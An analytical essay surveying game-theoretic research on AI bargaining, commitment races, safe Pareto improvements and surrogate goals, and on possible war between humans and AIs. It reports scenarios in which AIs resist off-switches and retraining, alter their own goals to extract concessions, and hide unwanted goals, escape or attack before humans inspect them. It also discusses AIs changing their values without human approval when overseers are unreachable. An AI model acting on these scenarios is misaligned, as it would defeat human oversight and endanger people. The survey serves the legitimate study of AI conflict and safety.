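A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* had once thought that verifying a neural network was of little practical use, because an AI could modify itself or build a successor. But the commenter argued that an AI could bind itself in advance to use one particular network for a decision, for example through a blockchain. In some situations, its rivals would then need to verify only that network. The commenter also thought that examining an advanced network might be easier than hiding bad intentions in one.

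This suggestion is useful because B only needs to know what one fixed network will do in one kind of situation, not everything A might think or want. B can run its copy as often as it likes, and the network cannot learn from the tests or change afterwards. Clifton's limit on computation also matters less, since A can choose a small network for this purpose even if A itself is very complex.

The two sides could make the check complete by restricting the network's inputs. If it received only 20 yes-or-no signals, such as whether B had launched a missile or moved its troops, there would be 1,048,576 possible inputs, and B could test every one. B would then know exactly what the network would do without understanding how it worked, so A could not hide a trigger in it.

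Such a network would resemble the automatic devices in the table and share their faults. Twenty signals cannot describe every crisis, and a false signal could start a war that a more flexible AI would have avoided. According to the essay, unusual weather has nearly caused nuclear warning systems to trigger launches by mistake. More signals would make the network more flexible but harder to check. With 60, it would have more than a billion billion possible inputs.

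A blockchain can record which network A has promised to use, but it cannot ensure that this network controls A's missiles. B would still have to inspect the connection between the network and the weapons, and look for weapons that are not connected to it.

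## When the power to commit causes conflict

Suppose A and B overcome all these difficulties, so that each can bind itself to any policy and prove that it has done so, and neither has any secrets. Private information and broken promises can then no longer cause a war between them, but their power to bind themselves can. If each binds itself to fight unless it gets at least 55% of the good, they will fight, because both demands cannot be met and neither side can back down. Clifton treats incompatible commitments as a separate cause of conflict, which better credibility and disclosure do not remove.

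### Winning by giving up a choice

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. The usual illustration is Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so an opponent who sees this must swerve to avoid a crash.

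Suppose A and B play a similar game over how to divide a good worth 1. They are evenly matched and war destroys a fifth of the good, so war is worth 0.40 to each. Each hands its side of the negotiation to a program that it cannot replace. A firm program demands 0.55 and fights if it gets less. A flexible program asks for 0.50 but accepts 0.45. Two flexible programs therefore get 0.50 each, and a firm program gets 0.55 against a flexible one, which gets 0.45. Two firm programs go to war and get 0.40 each.

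| | B is flexible | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.45, 0.55 |
| **A is firm** | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.40 |

If A submits a firm program first and B sees it, B does best to be flexible, because it gets 0.45 that way and only 0.40 by being firm. A gets 0.55 because it can no longer accept less.

The danger arises when both sides must choose before seeing the other's choice. If A thinks B will be firm with probability y, A expects a payoff of 0.55 − 0.15y from being firm and 0.50 − 0.05y from being flexible. Being firm is better whenever y is below one half. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side is therefore firm half the time, and they go to war in a quarter of cases. Each gets 0.475 on average, less than the 0.50 each would get if both were flexible. These wars occur even though both sides know all the payoffs and both programs carry out their commitments.

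The game also has two peaceful equilibria, each with one side firm and the other flexible. But A prefers one and B prefers the other, and the game provides no basis for choosing between the two equilibria.

Letting the programs read each other does not solve the problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for owners who prefer different times. One possible program insists on its owner's favourite time but gives way if the other program's code shows that it will never yield. An owner who expects to face this program does best to submit one that never yields. If both owners reason this way, they submit two unyielding programs and get no meeting, because the programs read each other only after the owners have chosen them.

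### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this logic could push AIs to commit too early. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences, and so do not care who started a dispute. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to any threat it believes. In the game above, committing first instead of second is worth 0.10. Both agents would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing slightly before the other.

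An agent commits "first" if it commits before learning what its rival has done, even if the rival committed earlier in time. Agents give way only to commitments they know about, so the rival's earlier commitment cannot sway an agent that committed before looking. An AI therefore has a reason to avoid inspecting others until it has fixed its own demands.

Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard definitions of a reasonable deal, but the Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the AGIs meet years later, they are locked into all-out war.

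A small difference between such standards would be enough to cause war. Suppose war would destroy the whole good, and A values each extra share less the more it already has, so that a share x is worth √x to A and x to B. The Nash solution gives A a third of the good, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38%. If A has bound itself to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their claims add up to about 5% more than the whole good, and they will fight and destroy all of it.

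Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI may not foresee this problem and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to commit early applies before it has had time to work one out. Kokotajlo held these claims weakly and was not certain that the problem was a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, proposed that an AI could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now hopes only that the solution could stop a small overlap in demands from ending in disaster.

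Whether the power to commit causes conflict depends largely on how quickly each side can verify the other's commitments. In an example from the 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AIs, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but the other needs time to verify this. Both may lock in the demand before either learns what the other has done. If verification were instant, the slower AI would see the other's demand and could settle for less. Faster verification should therefore help AIs that are already in contact, but it cannot undo commitments they made before they met.

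### Threats that a rival believes

The power to commit also makes threats more effective. Suppose A and B hold half the good each, and A threatens war unless B hands over 0.05. War would leave each with 0.40, so if A cannot bind itself to fight, B ignores the threat and A does not attack. If A can bind itself, B does better to hand over the 0.05 and keep 0.45.

But some of A's targets may have bound themselves never to give in. If a fifth have done so and A cannot tell which, A gains 0.05 from a threat four times in five and loses 0.10 once in five. Its average gain is 0.02, so it makes threats, and one in five leads to war. Without the power to commit, there would have been no threats and no wars. This fits Clifton's warning that making commitments more credible could embolden actors to threaten more often and increase the total losses from conflict. If A could see which targets would refuse,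 it would leave them alone, so binding commitments are most dangerous when others cannot yet see them.

People today fairly rarely make threats that would be damaging to carry out, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might do so more often. An AI might only have to change its code to commit itself to lifelong revenge, which few people could do at will. Some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than any human. A bad reputation may also deter AIs less if they don't expect to deal with many other powerful agents. These reasons are plausible, but they depend on how many AIs of similar strength there are.

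An AI could also change what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops a suggestion by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro that an AI might get a better outcome by altering its goals and then revealing them to an opponent. Suppose A makes itself value fighting for its own sake, which raises the value of war to A from 0.40 to 0.54. B inspects A, sees that it will fight if offered less than 0.54, and concedes 0.55. By its original goals, A has gained 0.05 over an even split.

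If B makes the same change, each side needs at least 0.54, so no division can satisfy both and the original bargaining range of 0.40 to 0.60 disappears. The owners of two firm programs would still want a way out, whereas A and B would now prefer war to an even split. Inspection makes the change profitable, since A would gain nothing from new goals that B could not see.

Miller and colleagues argue that this challenges the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. They think an AI's intelligence would affect which changes it made, and that many kinds of AI might converge on similar ones.

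### A bargaining model without equilibrium

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) sets out a general model of such situations. It divides an interaction between two AIs, Alice and Bob, into the phases before and after time T, when both first know which single program the other has committed to. After T, the programs bargain by stating their demands and what they will do if the talks fail, and they either agree on a division or lock in incompatible demands.

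Before T, each AI can take three kinds of action. It can commit to some limits on the program it will use. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking further or developing new ways to commit.

Commitments can be partial. For example, Alice might commit to never accepting less than half and leave everything else open. She could also hand her remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, or publish rules that require it to bargain impartially. Partial commitments let an AI gain something by moving early without fixing its whole strategy while it still knows little.

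In the model, an AI may also have reason to refuse information. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet bind herself to it. Bob might lock in a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects Alice to learn of it and give way. By closing the channel through which she would learn of it, Alice shows Bob that he has nothing to gain. But Bob may close his own channel for the same reason, and then both will commit without seeing what the other has done.

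DiGiovanni does not assume that the two AIs reach an equilibrium. Before T, an AI may have badly mistaken beliefs about the other's commitments, so it may choose a program that responds poorly to them. The folk theorem is another reason not to assume equilibrium, since it allows so many equilibria that two rational agents could aim for different ones. DiGiovanni also does not assume that the AIs commit at the same moment, have fixed abilities, maximise expected utility or share a decision theory.

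In the game of firm and flexible programs, the risk of war is one in four only if both sides correctly estimate that the other is firm half the time. If each puts that probability at 30%, both will be firm and war is certain. If each puts it at 70%, both will be flexible and there will be no war.

The model is qualitative and assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information. It has only two agents, so reputation plays no part, and it does not represent the choices of the AIs' developers. DiGiovanni doubts that adding private information or weaker commitments would change which remedies look most promising.

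### Giving way only sometimes

Clifton mentions a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents that have different standards of fairness. An agent accepts an unfair demand only some of the time, so that the other side does not gain by making it. In the game above, if B gives way to a firm program with probability z, A expects 0.55z + 0.40(1 − z) from being firm. This is no more than 0.50 if z is at most two-thirds. B can therefore remove A's reason to be firm without refusing every time.

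B's policy deters A only if A knows about it before committing. If A has already committed, expecting B to give way, they fight at least a third of the time. The proposal also assumes that B knows what it considers fair, and if B's standard is unreasonable, B would punish reasonable offers.

Clifton also suggests layers of conditional commitments. If the two sides' first commitments are incompatible, they use a second bargaining procedure to try to resolve the dispute, and a third if that fails. For example, A could use a program that demands 0.55 but accepts less if it detects that B's program is also firm.

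The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that an AI might reject even this because its opponent could exploit it. If B sees that A will drop its demand whenever the two demands clash, B can demand more. Suppose A's second layer accepts 0.45 from a firm B. B then gets 0.55 by being firm, and A's supposedly firm program is no better than a flexible one. A second layer therefore has to reduce the damage of a clash without rewarding the side that caused it.

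### Replacing the war but not the bargaining

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves no side worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert full of oil. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other. If both send armies, there is a devastating war. Either country could send only its leader, but it would lose if the other sent an army, so by default both send armies.

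The two countries can do better if they give their representatives new instructions, each on condition that the other does too:

1. Neither representative may raise an army.
2. Each still chooses whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other.
3. If both demand it, each must treat the result as being as bad as war, for example because it determines their pay.

To the representatives, the new game is the same as the old one, so they should make the same choices. Whenever those choices would have led to war, they now lead only to a harmless standoff. If the same method were applied to firm and flexible programs, two firm sides would divide the good equally, but their programs would still score that outcome as 0.40. The programs would therefore still be firm half the time, but their owners would average 0.50 instead of 0.475.

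Oesterheld and Conitzer do not need to know how the representatives would have bargained, but they do make two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option if a different one would be better whatever the other side does, and that removing such options does not change how they play. The second is that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions seem reasonable for faithful representatives. It is harder to meet the requirement that the representatives really treat a harmless standoff like a war, even though their owners do not.

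The Center on Long-Term Risk gives single combat as a historical precedent for safe Pareto improvements. Another is counting coup, a custom among some Native American peoples in which a warrior won honour by touching an enemy. The simulated wars discussed earlier would also count as a safe Pareto improvement if both sides made the same demands they would have made before a real war.

### Surrogate goals

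A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it under this name in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to its existing goals, in the hope that threats will target this goal instead of the others.

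Clifton gives the example of an AI that learns to take a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against the things its overseer cares about. Another actor that wants a concession can then threaten to simulate clouds, and the AI is as likely to give in as it would be if those things were threatened. If the AI refuses and the other actor carries out the threat, nobody gets hurt.

For this to work, B must be able to verify that the AI has the new goal and must have a reason to prefer the new threat. The AI could provide that reason by being as likely to give in to a cloud threat as to the original threat, if the cloud threat is slightly easier for B to carry out. But if cloud threats are much easier to carry out, B will make more threats than before.

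*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines why this balance is hard to strike. B may be the only one who knows how much it would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, since the losses include damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties. In the earlier example, A gained 0.05 from a successful threat and lost 0.10 by carrying out a failed one, so threatening was worthwhile only if the target gave in more than two-thirds of the time. If A lost only 0.02 by carrying out a failed threat, threatening would be worthwhile whenever the target gave in more than about 29% of the time. The target could restore the balance by giving in less often to cloud threats. But a target that doesn't know how much the threatener would lose might give in too rarely, and the threatener would then return to threatening people.

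### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether agents that do have beliefs about each other would choose a safe Pareto improvement on their own. They design renegotiation programs, each with a default strategy and a way of replacing a bad result. If both sides submit one, the programs compute the outcome their defaults would produce. If that outcome would be wasteful, each program proposes one that is better for both sides. If the proposals match, the programs adopt that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

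The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands half the influence over those values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. Both AIs keep their demands, but they agree that if the talks fail, they will compete for control without the device. They still have a conflict, but both are more likely to survive it.

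DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side can always expect to do at least as well if it turns its program into one that renegotiates. The proof assumes that nobody punishes a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that both sides submit programs at the same time, know all the payoffs and can read each other's code precisely.

The two sides may still disagree about which improvement to adopt, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. To reduce it, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome that is in both. Under further assumptions about beliefs, this guarantees each side at least the payoff from its least favourite efficient outcome.

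If the three deals in the table are the only ones possible in the game above, each side's guaranteed minimum is 0.45, which is better than war. But if A and B can divide the good in any way, each side's least favourite efficient outcome is getting nothing, so the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, which is worse than the 0.40 a side can expect from war. The theorem therefore protects against wars that are worse for both sides than complete surrender, such as mutual annihilation, but not against most of the wars that states have fought.

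### Whether a gentler fallback invites larger demands

If a clash does less damage, each side has less reason to avoid one. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers face it when people take more risks because they are insured. Suppose A and B, in the game of firm and flexible programs, agree on a fallback, so that two firm programs lead to something less destructive than war. The sides may keep making the same demands, or they may take the fallback into account when they choose their programs.

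| What happens if both are firm | Payoff to each | How often each is firm if it counts on the fallback | Average payoff if demands stay the same | Average payoff if demands adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, which destroys 0.20 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| A fallback that wastes 0.15 | 0.425 | 67% | 0.481 | 0.467 |
| A fallback that wastes 0.10 | 0.45 | 100% | 0.488 | 0.45 |
| A fallback that wastes nothing | 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

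If demands stay the same, every fallback helps. If demands adjust, a fallback that halves the waste leaves both sides worse off than they were under the threat of war, because being flexible no longer gains them anything. Only a fallback that wastes less than 0.05 makes up for the extra clashes. Even a fallback that wastes nothing can lead to more wars, because an A that has become firm all the time will sometimes meet a B that has no fallback. If that B is firm half the time, they will go to war in half of cases instead of a quarter.

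The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects AIs to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. It describes two possible tests. Under "participation independence", A demands what it would have demanded if B had refused to take part. Under "foreknowledge independence", A demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that B would refuse. If A demands 60% whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had expected B to refuse, it passes the first test and fails the second.

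Researchers have not settled which test AIs need to pass. In the worked case, the first test is too weak. A passes it even if A is always firm because it counts on B's fallback. B still does better by taking part than by fighting, but both can end up with 0.45 instead of 0.475. The second test rules this out but is harder to verify, since B would have to know what A would have done with different beliefs.

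The Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges a flaw of this kind in the set-based programs designed by DiGiovanni and colleagues. The programs offer their fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems likely to solve this, but nobody has yet confirmed it formally. An AI might also ignore the details of its rival's program and bargain harder against any rival known to use safe Pareto improvements.

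Surrogate goals may avoid some of these difficulties if an AI adopts them before it makes any other commitment. The AI then already dislikes the surrogate threats when it sets its demands, so it has no reason to be reckless. If it sets its demands first, it may ask for too much because it knows its successor will bear the consequences.

### Keeping the clash expensive

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, offer a way to avoid war without making a clash any cheaper for the two sides. In their "token games", the players choose between symbolic moves, such as words on slips of paper, and bind themselves to real actions that depend on the result. Their version with an outside bettor would work like this for A and B:

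1. A and B agree never to fight. If both programs are firm, they divide the good equally and each pays 0.10 to whoever holds a certain contract. Each is left with 0.40, as after a war.
2. Before they choose their programs, they sell the contract to an outsider and agree to share the price equally.
3. A third party keeps the price secret until the bargaining is over.

Each outcome now gives A and B what it gave them before, plus a fixed sum, so neither has a reason to become firmer. If the outsider expects both sides to be firm a quarter of the time, it values the contract at 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. At that price, A and B receive 0.025 each, which raises their average from 0.475 to 0.50, the most they could get from peace. Any price above zero would leave both better off.

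Payments between A and B would not work here. Three of the four outcomes already divide the whole good, so helping one side in any of them would hurt the other. A and B could both gain only from a change to the fourth outcome, and that would change their reasons for being firm.

The scheme works only if A and B make no other commitments before the sale. The outsider must also be unable to influence them, because it profits if they clash. This condition would be hard to meet for a contract on a war between two great powers, because few outsiders rich enough to buy it would be unable to interfere. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that if nobody will buy the contract, two separate pairs of players could exchange contracts instead.

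They also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on random two-player games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Token games with payments between the players produced improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. But payments also made it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, since they could now argue over how to share the gains.

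### Commitments that rule out the remedies

All of these remedies require some restraint before the bargaining begins. A program already bound to fight for 0.55 under all circumstances cannot renegotiate, however good the alternative. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help. It worries more that early AIs, or the people directing them, will make crude commitments that rule out these improvements. In April 2026 it reported that the models it had tried were mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material.

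A safety rule could have the same effect. Developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which is a sensible precaution against the AI drifting from its intended goals. But if a war had already killed the humans, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone, and expects this exception to add little risk. That may be too optimistic, because the AI itself would have to judge whether a new goal was a harmless surrogate and whether its overseers were really out of reach.

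## War between humans and AIs

Humans and AIs could go to war for the same reasons as two states, and Goldstein (*AI and Society*, 2025) thinks those reasons would be unusually strong. The argument concerns AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan around what others will do, and are about as powerful as humanity. It assumes that both sides mostly act rationally. In the worked cases, A now stands for AIs and B for humans.

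### Disagreement about who would win

Neither side could judge its chances of winning from past wars, because humans and AIs have never fought one. Goldstein adds that nobody knows how to convert a model's score on a multiple-choice test into odds of victory. The two sides might fight over data and networks instead of land, and biological weapons may not affect software. AIs may also make decisions in nanoseconds and behave in ways that their testing did not reveal.

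All this would make both sides uncertain, but uncertainty alone does not cause war. Suppose both sides think the AIs' chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Each side then puts its own chance at 0.5. If war destroys a fifth of the disputed good, fighting is worth 0.40 to each side, and any share for the AIs between 0.40 and 0.60 is better for both than war. The bargaining range disappears only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1.25.

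Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives three reasons to expect disagreement as well:

- AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence in different ways.
- Humans may be overconfident. Many may see AIs as tools that nobody needs to bargain with, and so put their own chance of winning at 1. There is then no possible deal if the AIs put theirs above 0.25.
- Both sides have a motive to bluff, and a bluff is more likely to work when the other side has little idea of the truth.

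Bluffing fits the bargaining model best, since even perfectly rational actors would bluff. Overconfidence seems likely, but it is a failure of rationality, which the model leaves out. Actors can also read the same evidence differently, as humans already do with evidence about AI. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR saw an unpublished version of the AI company's report and a large amount of internal data. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

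### How fast the balance could shift

Goldstein expects AIs to be a rising power. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs increasingly help build better AIs. Sudden jumps in power are the most dangerous, partly because they leave the declining side little time to find allies or strengthen itself. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent such a jump.

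The best recent evidence on the pace of AI progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main finding, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

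Doubling the pace at which AIs gain power can be enough to cause a preventive war. In the earlier example, the benefits at stake are worth 100 in total, A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and B can get 48 by attacking at once. Suppose A is the AIs and B is humans, and the AIs let humans keep all the benefits until the rise is complete. If the rise takes twelve periods, peace is worth about 50 to humans, so they do not attack. If it takes six, peace is worth about 47, so they attack.

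METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, not an AI's chance of winning a war. An AI that writes code twice as well may be little more dangerous if humans still run the power stations and chip factories.

It also matters whether the acceleration will compound. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If so, the compounding is probably weaker, since chips and electricity take time to supply.

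Humans are an unusual declining power because they are building their own rival. Germany could not stop Russia's growth without a war, whereas humans could decide not to train the next model. That is hard because no single human actor makes this decision. According to Chan and Huamani, in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, while METR was still studying how much the company had sped up.

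Humans might also lose little by attacking early. If they could switch off a still-weak AI and lose only 5% of what is at stake, including the value of its work, Powell's condition for preventive war would hold once they expected the AI's chance of winning to rise by more than about 5 percentage points.

### Off-switches and self-improvement

An AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it becomes more capable and nobody can turn it off. Goldstein therefore expects AIs to want to improve themselves and to resist off-switches. Disputes over self-improvement and off-switches are about future power, like the dispute over the Golan Heights. An AI that accepts an off-switch will be weaker in every later dispute, as will humans who let AIs improve themselves. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited improvement would shift some power to the AIs.

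But a small shift in power does not always cause war. As with the ridge in the earlier example, a side that sets the terms will fight only if giving way lowers its chance of winning by at least 0.25. If the AIs set the terms and an off-switch for every data centre would cut their chance from 0.4 to 0.1, they would fight rather than accept it. They might accept a switch that covered a third of the data centres and cut their chance to 0.3. If humans set the terms, the AIs might fight over even this smaller switch, because they would get nothing in return for their lost strength.

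### Missing focal points

Goldstein's third cause concerns how a war would be fought. Both sides may want to limit it, for example by sparing cities, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. The payoffs in Goldstein's game are as follows, with the AIs' payoff listed first.

| | Humans limit the war | Humans wage total war |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs limit the war** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
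| **AIs wage total war** | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

If one side thinks the other will hold back with probability y, its expected payoff is 0.4y from holding back and 0.1 + 0.2y from total war, so it holds back only if y is above one half.

Schelling argued that people solve coordination problems with focal points, options that stand out to everyone. If several people must each name the same positive number without talking, they tend to pick 1. In war, shorelines, national borders, and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can serve as limits on the fighting. During the Korean War, China and the United States fought in Korea but did not try to conquer each other's territory.

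A limit on fighting works best if both sides can observe it and can respond in kind when the other breaks it. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in exchange for AIs sparing theirs. The computers that run the AIs may also be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating focal points deliberately, by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster.

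Goldstein classifies a lack of focal points as a commitment problem, but in this game neither side gains by breaking a limit that the other observes, because its payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. This is a coordination problem, so talking beforehand could help. Talking might not be enough, because a side that planned total war would also promise restraint. It would get 0.3 if the other side believed the promise and 0.1 if it did not.

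A lack of focal points would make a war worse, but it should also make both sides more eager to avoid one. The bargaining range for the AIs' share runs from 0.4 to 0.6 if both sides expect a limited war, and from 0.1 to 0.9 if both expect total war. The lack of focal points is therefore more a reason to fear escalation than to expect war, unless one side starts a fight that it wrongly thinks will stay small.

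### When one side is far stronger

Goldstein leaves out AIs that are far stronger than humanity, comparing such a conflict to people stepping on anthills. The bargaining model still allows a deal in this case, but one that leaves humans very little. If the AIs would win with probability 0.99 and war would destroy 1% of the disputed good, any deal must give the AIs about 98% to 99% of it and humans the remaining 1% to 2%. A small misjudgement on either side could prevent even that deal.

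Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, similarly restrict their analysis to AIs that are too strong for humans to control reliably but not strong enough to be sure of defeating humanity. They think this range is wide and that such AIs will dominate the near and medium term. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, AIs could pass through that range in months, leaving little time to negotiate.

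### Who the two sides are

Separate AIs would need some way to act together. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike against their employers, then pooling money for research, voting on joint decisions, and finally raising taxes to pay for their own police. They could also fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars. Salib and Goldstein suggest that there may be only one AI actor when human-level AI first appears. Copies with identical goals could coordinate, and the first such system might draw investment away from others. A single actor seems doubtful while several companies are racing to build human-level AI.

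Humans are not a single actor, and those who provoke a war with an AI may suffer only part of the harm. Fearon set aside wars of this kind. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not want, benefits from replacing it. But Salib and Goldstein point out that the AI might retaliate against anyone who would take the company's side. Suppose a shutdown is worth 1 to the company but has a 1% chance of provoking an attack that does 1,000 of harm to humanity, including 10 to the company. The company expects to gain 0.9, while humanity as a whole expects to lose 9.

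One of Goldstein's remedies is to build AIs with very different designs, or to give them loyalties to different countries, so that they find it hard to unite. This would weaken them in a war, but it would also make peace harder to negotiate, because nobody could bind all the AIs to a treaty.

### One-sided inspection

Humans can copy an AI and test the copies in thousands of staged crises. They can also read some of what happens inside it, though far from all. An AI cannot test a government this way. It can study laws, budgets and speeches, and may become very good at predicting people, but predicting what a government will do does not commit that government to keeping its promises.

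Human inspection of AIs mainly reduces private information. In the strong-or-weak case, it would remove the risk of war, though only humans would gain. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AIs partly because privacy would make it harder for humans to estimate what AIs can do. AIs would still be uncertain about humans, and an AI that does not know what losses humans would accept may demand too much.

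Inspection could also help with one part of the commitment problem. If humans could verify that an AI would keep its promises after it grew stronger, they would have less reason to attack it now.

The AI would still have to trust the humans. Suppose an AI has a 0.3 chance of winning, so that war is worth 0.24 to it. If it submits to inspection and humans keep their word, it gets 0.34. If they use what they learn to shut it down, it gets nothing. It does better to submit only if it thinks the probability that they will keep their word is above about 0.71.

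Salib and Goldstein give reasons for an AI to be less confident than that. Humans can repeal any right they grant, and they will be tempted to if it burdens them. A company that finds that an AI shares only 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. Better inspection makes such a discovery more likely, so an AI with unwanted goals has a stronger motive to hide them, escape or attack before anyone looks. One-sided inspection can therefore reduce the humans' uncertainty while increasing the AI's fear of betrayal.

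### Better measurement and slower growth

Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, research into how AIs work internally, and war games that involve AIs. These would not have to be very precise to be useful. In the strong-or-weak case, humans gamble on a low offer because the AIs' chance of winning could be either 0.4 or 0.8. If testing narrowed the possibilities to 0.5 and 0.6, humans would get 0.52 from a safe offer and an average of 0.516 from a low one, so they would make the safe offer and there would be no war.

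Even this may be difficult. METR spent 11 weeks on its assessment, and its estimate of the acceleration still ranges from barely any to almost a tripling. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers. A measurement that humans accept will not prevent a war if the AIs reject it, so Goldstein also suggests designing AIs to analyse evidence as people do. The AIs might then share our mistakes, but if both sides made the same mistakes, they would still agree about the odds.

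Goldstein also proposes limiting how fast AIs improve and how much they help improve other AIs. Such a cap can avert a preventive war without stopping progress. If war would destroy a fifth of the disputed good, the cap only has to keep the expected rise in the AIs' chance of winning below about 0.25.

Tadepalli thinks the evidence from Anthropic favours rules that restrict computing power for research. The post uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

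(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research computing power)<sup>0.45</sup>,

where labour includes work by AIs. Halving the computing power while labour stayed the same would slow progress by about 27%. Computing power is also easier to count than ideas. But a company or country that accepted a cap would need to know that its rivals had done so too, and an AI that wanted to improve itself might treat the cap as a reason to fight.

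### Rights to trade and own property

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They start from a game in which each side either leaves the other alone or attacks, trying to disempower it permanently. Human attacks include shutting an AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
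| **AIs leave humans alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **AIs attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the surprise-attack game, so both sides attack. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein chose the payoffs for illustration and accept that other games might describe the situation better.

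They first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. In their model, humans then make the AIs work for them, which gives the AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. The AIs obey because rebelling would give them only 1,000. But this result is sensitive to how much a lone attacker gets. If that were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have at most 3,999 to divide with obedient AIs. The AIs would want at least 1,000 of it, so humans would get less than the 3,000 they could have by leaving the AIs alone.

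Humans and AIs can both gain from contracts. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Courts can enforce small trades like this, but a contract not to start a war would be worthless because no court would survive to enforce it. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the 5,000 that either could get from a surprise attack, so both sides have a reason to keep the peace and go on trading.

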